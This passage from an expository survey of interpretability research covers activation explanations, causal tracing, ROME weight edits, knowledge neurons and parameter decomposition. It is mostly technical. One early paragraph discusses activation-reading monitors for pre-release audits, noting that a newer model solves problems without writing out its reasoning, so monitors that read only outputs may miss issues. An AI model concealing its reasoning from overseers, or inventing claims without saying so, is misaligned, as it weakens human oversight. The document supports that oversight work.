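More training may not solve this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their models. Chen proposes judging a description by how well it predicts the whole range of activations compatible with it, instead of a single one. In Qwen,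 Gemma and Apertus models, this method kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests closer to what an auditor would want to know, including whether the descriptions reveal knowledge the model hasn't stated and whether they show that the model made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell. They also reduced the number of false claims and improved the results by giving activations from several layers and positions to the autoencoder.

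Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the company's interpretability team sees a growing need for monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer issues. Such a monitor can be useful even if only a readout claim supports it, because it has to detect what a model is representing during a run but doesn't have to find the weights responsible.

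## Experiments that change the weights

A claim about where a model stores knowledge is a claim about its weights, so the most direct test is to change some of them and see how the model's answers change. The best-known experiments of this kind are based on interpreting an MLP as a lookup table.

### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls each row of A in MLP(x) = B · σ(A · x) a *key* and the matching column of B its *value*. The researchers studied a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the first nine layers mostly responded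 to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes". Keys in later layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

Geva and colleagues read the values by multiplying each one by the output matrix, as the logit lens does with activations. They then checked whether the top-scoring word was the next word in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The early layers may have scored badly only because this kind of decoding is unreliable there.

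This reading is appealing because keys and values are the model's own weights, so researchers don't have to fit anything to obtain them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these units are almost as easy to interpret as features that do have to be fitted. But a single value rarely determines what a layer outputs. Between 10% and 50% of the keys were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of any of its values. An MLP could therefore store a fact without storing it in any one column.

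### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed *causal tracing* to find out which layers matter for a fact. It uses three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the answer is "Seattle", and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
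3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" is the effect of that activation.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token around layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the drop.

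Meng and colleagues then compared MLPs with attention. Restoring the output of one MLP had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the largest effect was 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

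Causal tracing changes activations, not weights, so on its own it supports a claim about function. It is also coarse, since its ten-layer window covers a fifth of the model. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

### The ROME edit

To test their account on the weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes the matrix B in one MLP. They treat B as an associative memory, like the one that Nichani and colleagues analysed. The key is now the whole vector k = σ(A · x) of hidden activations instead of a single row of A, and B · k is the value that the layer returns. To insert a new key k\* with a new value v\*, they replace B with

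B′ = B + Λ · (C⁻¹ · k\*)ᵀ

where

Λ = (v\* − B · k\*) / ((C⁻¹ · k\*)ᵀ · k\*)

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The terms are as follows:

- **k\*** is the key for "Space Needle". It is the average of the hidden activations at the last token of the name, over texts in which different short passages come before it.
- **v\*** is an MLP output that would make the model answer "Paris". An optimiser finds it by trying to make "Paris" likely while keeping the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" the same.
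- **v\* − B · k\*** is the difference between the output the researchers want and the one the layer gives now.
- **C** shows which directions other keys tend to use. Meng and colleagues estimate it from the keys that occur when the model reads Wikipedia text. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of k\* that are common in other keys.
- **(C⁻¹ · k\*)ᵀ · k\*** is a single number that scales the change so that B′ · k\* equals v\* exactly.

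A small example shows what C does. Suppose keys have two entries, most keys lie near the first axis, and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹ · k\* = (0.01, 1) and the scaling number is 1.01. The edit changes the output for k\* by the full amount and the output for the common key (1, 0) by 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of that amount. Without C, the output for the common key would change by half the full amount.

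ROME edits real weights, but two of the quantities it uses, C and v\*, are fitted. In GPT-2 XL, C has about 41 million entries, four times as many as B. The value v\* is a bigger concern, because the optimiser searches for any vector that leads the later layers to output "Paris". Researchers supply that answer, just as they supply a probe's labels.

The formula also works for any value of B · k\*. Even if the layer had returned nothing for "Space Needle", the same procedure would insert Paris. A successful edit therefore shows that this layer can hold the new fact, but not that it held the old one. The edit also doesn't identify particular weights within the layer, because a rank-one change (the product of one column vector and one row vector) can alter every entry of B.

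### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for models to adopt. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. It should also carry over to paraphrases, but it shouldn't affect similar subjects for which the old answer is true. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which GPT-2 XL gave the desired result.

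| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three tests. For instance, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described Curie as collaborating with a fellow physician. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit.

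Edits also worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing locates a fact, it should also predict where the edit works best for that fact.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

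In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing effects with edit success for 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that researchers usually edit. For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers and applied ROME at the same layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

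At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

These numbers make the case against tracing look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain within most layers. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and goals. Besides inserting a false fact, they tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy, and forcing the right answer from a noisy subject. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance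 on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

The link was strongest in the last of these tasks, which Hase and colleagues designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Even there, they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

### Overwriting a fact and finding it

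Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer could override what other layers contribute.

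This reply is convincing. Network A's answer for Hendrix, for example, could be changed by editing a layer that held nothing about instruments.

But accepting the reply weakens the original case for storage, which used ROME edits to confirm the tracing results. If an edit can succeed almost anywhere, its success at the traced layer is very little evidence that the fact is stored there.

Tracing was no better at predicting where a fact could be erased than where it could be overwritten, although one might expect erasure to depend more on the fact's original location. This may be because Hase and colleagues erased facts by optimisation, which searches for any change that makes the right answer less likely. Such a change could add a signal that overrides the fact without removing it. Switching off existing parts of the model avoids this problem because it adds nothing new.

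### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a fact is stored in a handful of MLP neurons, which they called *knowledge neurons*. To find them, researchers raise a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and add up its effect on the probability of the right answer at each step. They keep the neurons that score highly on many prompts for the same fact.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied this method to grammar. Their version adjusts a threshold until between two and five neurons remain, so the small number is partly built into the search. In BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". The search found the second neuron for every pairing of a plural determiner with a noun that they tested. By several measures, grammatical number was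 as localised as facts are.

Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely, and also "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often goes with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. In the tests they report, these changes altered at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a singular and a plural form. For facts, they cite earlier results in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

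Niu and colleagues also found that ROME edits don't extend to some statements that ought to follow from them. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

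How much these failures matter depends partly on what counts as knowledge. A model could store the link from "Canada" to "Ottawa" in one place and the reverse link in another. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the reverse of a fact needs a separate edit. The failures therefore show that what a person would call one fact may be several separate items in the weights, but not that ROME edited the wrong place for the original statement.

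### Different neurons for different wordings

Even rephrasing a question can change which neurons seem to matter. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording of a fact. They then measured consistency as

(neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

If a fixed set of neurons held the fact, its score would be close to 1. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. With a fixed threshold, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B were inconsistent under all three search methods. These percentages depend on the threshold, but even the facts above it had low scores, averaging between 0.16 and 0.19 in Llama 3.

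Chen and colleagues then set the weights of the selected neurons to zero. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. Higher scores are better in the middle three columns. The last column gives the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
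| Consistent | for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | for all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording erased the facts more effectively but seriously damaged the rest of the model. Neither set of neurons meets the minimum standard for claiming that it stores a fact.

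Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a query, its knowledge neurons became less active, while those for other wordings changed little. But the model may still have some storage shared across wordings. Choosing neurons that were active across wordings gave a score of 0.30 on other wordings and 0.88 on unrelated questions, with a 9% rise in perplexity. The search also finds neurons that affect the answer, some of which may only help retrieve or express a fact stored in other weights.

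### Several routes through the layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for redundancy at the level of whole layers. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first found the earliest layer after which the activation at "Angela Merkel" could stay fixed without changing the answer, "German". On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. They then looked for earlier layers they could skip. A skipped layer received activations from a run on Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, while Merkel's activation went straight to the next layer on the path. If the model still answered "German", the answer didn't depend on the skipped layer receiving Merkel's activation.

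The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one step. A third of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to continue into later layers, they found a different working path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, they could also combine the start of one path with the end of the other.

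Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is spread over many layers. They suggest that this may explain the results of Hase and colleagues, because an edit could work by changing a necessary step even if the fact is stored elsewhere. But the experiment by Hochman and colleagues is better evidence about retrieval than about storage. As they acknowledge, a layer on the path may extract part of the answer from the weights, prepare the activation for a later layer to do so, or convert the answer into a usable form. A path through five layers might therefore include only one layer that stores the fact.

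They also don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths when nobody intervenes. The location of those paths also depended on the method. When skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's earlier activation instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended around layer 18 rather than 14.

This kind of redundancy is a problem for experiments that remove weights. If a model can reach "German" by two routes, it may still give the right answer after researchers disable one of them, even if the weights on the disabled route stored the fact.

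### Different parameters for different tasks

The form of a question may matter as well as its wording. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model uses the same parameters when it fills in a blank, answers an open question, chooses from a list or judges whether a statement is true. They tested five relations, including which instruments people play.

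For each combination of a fact and a task, they trained a *mask* that selects some of the model's MLP neurons and attention heads. Training rewarded masks that met four conditions:

- Switching off the selected parts makes the model lose the answer in this task.
- Copying their activations into a prompt with the subject's name blanked out brings the answer back.
- Neither change affects the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in this task.
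- The mask selects as few parts as possible.

Such masks existed in all four models tested, which had between 7 and 27 billion parameters. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts reduced accuracy on the target task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on other tasks and other facts fell by at most 8%. Copying the activations recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost by blanking out the name. Elhelo and colleagues measured these figures on wordings they kept out of training. They required the masks for one fact not to overlap, but the masks barely overlapped even without this rule.

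Elhelo and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the same fact separately for different tasks. But the masks are themselves fitted. In OLMo-2-7B, training selects each mask from about 350,000 neurons and heads, favoring those that matter in only one task. These could include neurons that convert "French" from a shared store into the right kind of answer. Copying their activations would then restore the answer even if the fact was stored elsewhere. A control like Hewitt and Liang's would be to divide the wordings of a single task into two arbitrary groups and check whether training finds separate masks for those too.

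Elhelo and colleagues also tested for a single store without using masks. If all tasks used one store, a model that learned a fact for one task should soon be able to use it in any other task it can already do. They checked this at 105 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model still failed on the second task when it should have succeeded.

Task difficulty could explain part of this. Choosing "French" from a list requires less knowledge than producing it unprompted, so a weakly stored fact might be enough for the first task but not the second. Consistent with this, facts learned for a recognition task carried over 3% to 42% of the time, excluding true-or-false questions, compared with 40% to 90% for facts learned for a production task. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, facts learned for the harder tasks should almost always have carried over.

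Step-by-step reasoning gives further evidence that the separation isn't complete. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, switching off the parts for a task reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% if the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% if it reasoned in writing first. Reasoning also made the model more sensitive to losing parts associated with other tasks, which suggests that it can retrieve a fact in another way when the usual way fails.

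### Whether a fact has one location

For many facts in large language models, the question of where they are stored probably has no single answer. The best place to edit a fact can differ from where activations carry it, and the neurons that matter can change with the wording or the task. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, however, replacing the subject embeddings changed the facts, so the answer was fairly clear. It may also be clear for some facts in large models, but researchers have to establish this case by case.

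Editing the weights is a weak way to check where a fitted approximation locates a fact. Suppose a transcoder suggests that GPT-J stores the Space Needle's city in layer 9, and a ROME edit at layer 9 succeeds. That success is almost no evidence that the transcoder is right, because the edit would probably have succeeded at layer 5 or 13 too. A failed edit wouldn't refute the transcoder either, since another layer might have supplied the answer.

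A more informative test would use the approximation to predict a whole pattern of results. If a transcoder feature matches a real neuron, for example, researchers could use the transcoder to predict which wordings and tasks will fail when they switch that neuron off, and which will still work. They could then compare the results with those from switching off other neurons that are equally active. An even stricter test would calculate the edit from the approximation, without using an optimiser to find any vector that works. Researchers have begun to calculate edits this way by hand, using decompositions of the weights.

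## Decomposing the weights themselves

*Parameter decomposition* splits the model's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights, so each part is a piece of the model rather than of an imitation. If one of those parts held the fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, pointing to it would be a claim about where the model itself stores that fact.

### Parts that add up to the weights

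A model's weights can be split into a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, so the method needs rules for choosing one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) proposed three. The parts should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

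Their example of a stored fact is "The sky is blue". A model might implement it with several neurons in several layers, but they argue that it would still correspond to a single direction in the space of all the model's weights. Removing that component of the weights should change the output when the model uses the fact and leave it unchanged otherwise, which is close to the minimum standard for claiming that the fact is stored there.

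The first rule is enough to distinguish network A from network B, which have the matrix of facts F in different layers. The parts of network A must add up to A's weights, so F can only appear in the second layer.

The rules allow more than one way to split F. It can be split into two parts, one that gives "trumpet" for Davis and Armstrong and one that gives "guitar" for Stevens and Hendrix, or equally well into four, one for each musician. Either way, the layer needs only one part for any given musician, and the other parts contribute exactly zero. So whether "Davis plays the trumpet" is its own part depends on a further preference that the researchers supply.

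A part can also be necessary for an answer without containing the fact. Network A can't output "guitar" for Hendrix without the part of its first layer that passes Hendrix along, although that part has nothing to do with guitars. To find the fact, one has to look at both what each part reads and writes and which inputs require it.

The first version of the method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, used derivatives to estimate how much each part contributed to an output. It then ran the network with only the top few parts and trained them to reproduce that output. Braun and colleagues tested it on toy networks whose workings they knew. One network had learned to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found a part for each function. Removing half of the parts barely changed the output, as long as the part for the active function remained. A few parts had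 mixed two functions, and removing those changed the output more.

### Smaller parts and random removal

That method couldn't have handled a language model. Each part was as large as the whole network, so 1,000 parts would have needed 1,000 times the memory. Researchers had to guess in advance how many parts an input uses. The method also relied on derivatives, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

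*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. Each part is a rank-one piece, u · vᵀ, of a single matrix. Its output is u scaled by how far the input points along v, much as in a ROME edit. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, whereas standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't find more than the smaller of the two.

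They replaced the derivatives with a trained function that predicts how important each part is for each input. To check the predictions, they weakened the supposedly unimportant parts by random amounts and trained the system to keep the output the same. They tested this method only on toy networks, too.

### The adversarial version

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from April 2026, was the first to decompose the attention and MLP layers of a whole language model. In it, Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

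W = u₁ · v₁ᵀ + u₂ · v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the trained parts fail to cover. The sum is therefore exact by definition. Training keeps Δ small and always treats it as something the model doesn't need.

The procedure for a given text is as follows:

1. An importance network reads the model's activations and gives every part, at every position in the text, an importance g between 0 and 1.
2. Each part is then multiplied by m = g + (1 − g) · r, where r is also between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A part with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
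3. The model runs with these altered weights, and the researchers measure how far its predictions diverge from the original ones.
4. They do this with random values of r, and again with values that an adversary has chosen to do as much damage as it can.

The loss has five terms, with these weightings:

0.5 · L_adversarial + 0.5 · L_random + 0.0002 · L_importance + 0.0001 · L_frequency + 10⁷ · L_Δ

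The first two terms are the divergences from step 4. L_importance is the sum of the importance values, each raised to a power that shrinks during training, so training favors low importance values. L_Δ is the average squared entry of Δ.

Under L_frequency, a part that matters twice as often gets slightly more than twice the penalty. Two parts that each matter half the time therefore get a larger total penalty than four that each matter a quarter of the time. For the matrix F, this would favour one part per musician. Bushnaq and colleagues added the term because some parts were doing two unrelated jobs, but they say they aren't confident it is the best choice.

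The method removes parts in arbitrary combinations because some parts cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the score of "trumpet" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could wrongly classify both as unimportant. Removing only one of them changes the score by 5, which reveals the error.

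In a more extreme case, a decomposition could pass the weaker test even though its parts have nothing to do with how the model works. One could invent a separate part for each training text that produces the right output on its own, call it important for that text only, and add one last part so that all the parts add up to the model's weights. Keeping only the important part would then reproduce the model's output perfectly on every training text. The decomposition would fail under random or adversarial removal, because parts invented for other texts would stay partly switched on and spoil the output.

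### A language model with 67 million weights

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights and decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention layers and MLPs. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 parts (2.1%) at each position.

The table shows how well the model predicts new text when it runs on the parts alone, without Δ. A lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

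| Parts in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row shows that the parts add up to something very close to the model. In the last three rows, however, a version that keeps only the important parts performs no better than a model that stopped training about a tenth of the way through. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder gave a similar figure, 10%, though the two may not be comparable because the models are so different.

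The adversary does much more damage. It may only weaken parts that the importance network has called unimportant, and in these tests it has to make the same choices for a whole batch of 128 texts. The divergence from the original model depends on how many steps it gets to improve those choices:

| Adversary's steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

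Giving every token in this vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the output after 160 steps is much worse than a blind guess. Some combinations of "unimportant" parts are essential to the model.

Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each add a trivial amount to an output, 0.01 for half of them and −0.01 for the other half, so that together they cancel. An adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 5, although it would be strange to say that the model was using all 1,000. The adversary therefore has to make one choice for the whole batch, so that it can't exploit coincidences in a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to demand. They suggest that a decomposition is good enough if it survives the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice, but they think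 theirs should be considerably more robust than it is.

### Compared with transcoders

To compare the method with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once. For a given number of active elements, their parts raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, under all three ways of counting those elements. But the comparison favoured the parts, because they had been trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer. The advantage disappeared when the training objectives were the same. The parts still held up better than transcoders when judged by an objective they had not been trained on.

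A second difference, more important for locating facts, is that the number of parts in use seems to depend on the model and not only on the size of the decomposition. Larger transcoders split their features into ever narrower ones, so the number of features reflects the transcoder more than the model. But when the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above).

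The method also applies to attention, which transcoders for MLPs do not cover. Most of the query and key parts were spread across all the attention heads in their layer. In the second layer, removing one query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The pattern it supported was visible in several heads, so no single head was responsible for it.

### Six parts or 150

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that would keep this prediction. Their first search, which used no random or adversarial removal, found six parts. Four of the six form a chain that carries something like "female" from "princess", through the first MLP and the last attention layer, to the position of "lost". The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun.

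With only these six parts active, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, which is suspiciously higher than the original. When an adversary could partly switch other parts back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to raise the probability of "her", but they leave out everything that normally keeps the probability of other words low. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and even then the adversary could lower the probability of "her" to 0.443.

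The short explanation still has some value. Removing the last part in the "female" chain from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost his crown", the search without an adversary found another six parts. Using only those six, the model also predicted "his" for the princess sentence. This suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun unless something overrides it.

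Bushnaq and colleagues caution that explaining such a graph does not yet explain the model's computation. The lines between parts are attributions, which measure how strongly one part influenced another on this sentence. They don't give the function that relates the two parts, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. The attributions also rely on derivatives, which can underestimate an effect that passes through an attention head when the head already attends almost entirely to one token.

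### Rewriting emoticons by hand

If the parts are real pieces of the model, it should be possible to change its behaviour by rewriting one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the opening colon. Colons have many other uses, so the edit had to single out the ones that start emoticons.

Six parts in the third layer's MLP responded to the first character of an emoticon and to little else. The researchers took one of them and replaced the vector u that it writes with

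−α · o / ‖o‖

where o is the output matrix's vector for the token "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because v · x happens to be negative for emoticons. If v · x is −2 and α is 3, for example, the part now adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

As intended, the edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon. As a baseline, the researchers trained LoRAs, which are small updates, for the same matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers say they picked this task because it suited the method.

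Still, this is a stricter test than a ROME edit, because the researchers calculated the change from what they thought the part did. Its success is decent evidence that the part detects emoticons, but weaker evidence that the model's knowledge of emoticons was in that part, since five other parts also responded to emoticons and the new vector could have outweighed their effects.

### The fitted pieces that remain

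The parts add up exactly to the original weights, but training determines both the choice of parts and the claim about which ones matter. The importance network is the largest fitted object. Its published dimensions imply about 539 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. The parts started out with about 121 million numbers, while the matrices they decompose contain 28 million.

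The importance network also has information that the model lacks. It reads activations from every layer and from later positions in the text, while the model can use only the text up to the current position. This access is useful because whether a part matters at "Davis" can depend on the text that follows. But the network could, in principle, compute the right answer and select parts that happen to produce it, much as a probe can learn facts from its labels. Bushnaq and colleagues saw something like this when they rewarded the system for matching the model with only the important parts switched on. It did so almost perfectly, but they warn that the score doesn't show that the decomposition has captured more of the computation. They rely on the adversary to prevent this problem, but the adversary's search is only approximate.

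The decomposition also left out the embedding matrix, which doubles as this model's output matrix. It has 768 weights for each of 50,277 tokens, or 38.6 million in total, which is well over half of the model. This is a serious omission for anyone looking for facts, because small transformers can store all their facts in the embeddings.

In the princess example, the chain for "female" goes directly from the embedding of "princess" to a part in the first MLP that reads a single direction. If other female words also activate that part, their embeddings probably share the direction already, and the model would have stored the fact that a princess is female in the embedding table, which the researchers left out. If only "princess" activates it, the MLP is more likely to store the fact. Researchers can't tell which is true from the decomposition unless it includes the embeddings.

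Finally, each part belongs to one matrix, while a fact such as "The sky is blue" might involve several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues group only parts that tend to matter at the same position in the text. They didn't tune this step carefully and rarely used the groups. None of their case studies was about recalling such a fact.

### Tying the parts to activations

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to reach larger models by bringing activations back in. They argue that the weights alone don't say which of the many possible decompositions is the right one, and that the activations can narrow the choice. In their method, an encoder turns a residual-stream activation r into a sparse code. The code has to be good enough to rebuild r, as in a sparse autoencoder, and each active unit also switches on one rank-one part of the weight matrix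 W. Leaving out some details, the loss is

‖W · x − Σ u_c · (v_c · x)‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²

where x is the input to W, the sum runs over the parts that are switched on (32 on average), and r̂ is the rebuilt activation.

This loss doesn't require the parts to add up to W, and it includes no test of removing them in combination. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case of their method, and conclude that transcoders are a form of parameter decomposition. One could as easily conclude that their method is a form of transcoder, because it fits a sparse approximation of what W does on typical inputs, even though W is a known matrix that the model applies exactly.

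They compared their method with a transcoder-like version and with the adversarial method of Bushnaq and colleagues, on one weight matrix in each of three models. For the first score in the table, a language model receives four texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. For the second, they subtract selected parts from W and measure how concentrated the effect is on chosen features of a separate sparse autoencoder. A score of 1 is no better than subtracting random parts.

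| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Odd one out* | | | |
| Tied to activations | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder-like | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| *Edits to one feature, relative to random* | | | |
| Tied to activations | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder-like | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The adversarial method scored at or barely above chance on the two larger models. Ignoring parts with an importance below 0.1, which had helped in the original work, raised its first score to 0.53 in GPT-2 small but only to 0.22 and 0.26 in the larger two. These results may understate the method. Cao and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original work, and used the same penalty on importance for all three models, though Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the penalty usually needs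 retuning for each one. But nobody has yet shown that the adversarial method works on a model of this size.

The successful edits were also less precise than the ratios suggest. In Qwen3 8B, the intended feature accounted for only about 5% of the total change in the autoencoder's features.

Cao and colleagues also tried adding each of the older requirements back. Requiring the transcoder-like parts to add up to W lowered the odd-one-out score in Qwen3 8B from 0.60 to 0.36. Requiring them to survive random removal instead lowered it to 0.22. In these experiments, then, the parts that were easiest to describe were not the ones with the strongest evidence for being pieces of the weights. Cao and colleagues still think the second requirement is valuable and that their way of adding it may have been too simple.

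Whether the parts add up to W affects what an edit can show. If they do, subtracting one removes something that was in W. Otherwise, the subtraction is a change researchers calculated from a fitted approximation, and it can cancel an effect without removing its source.

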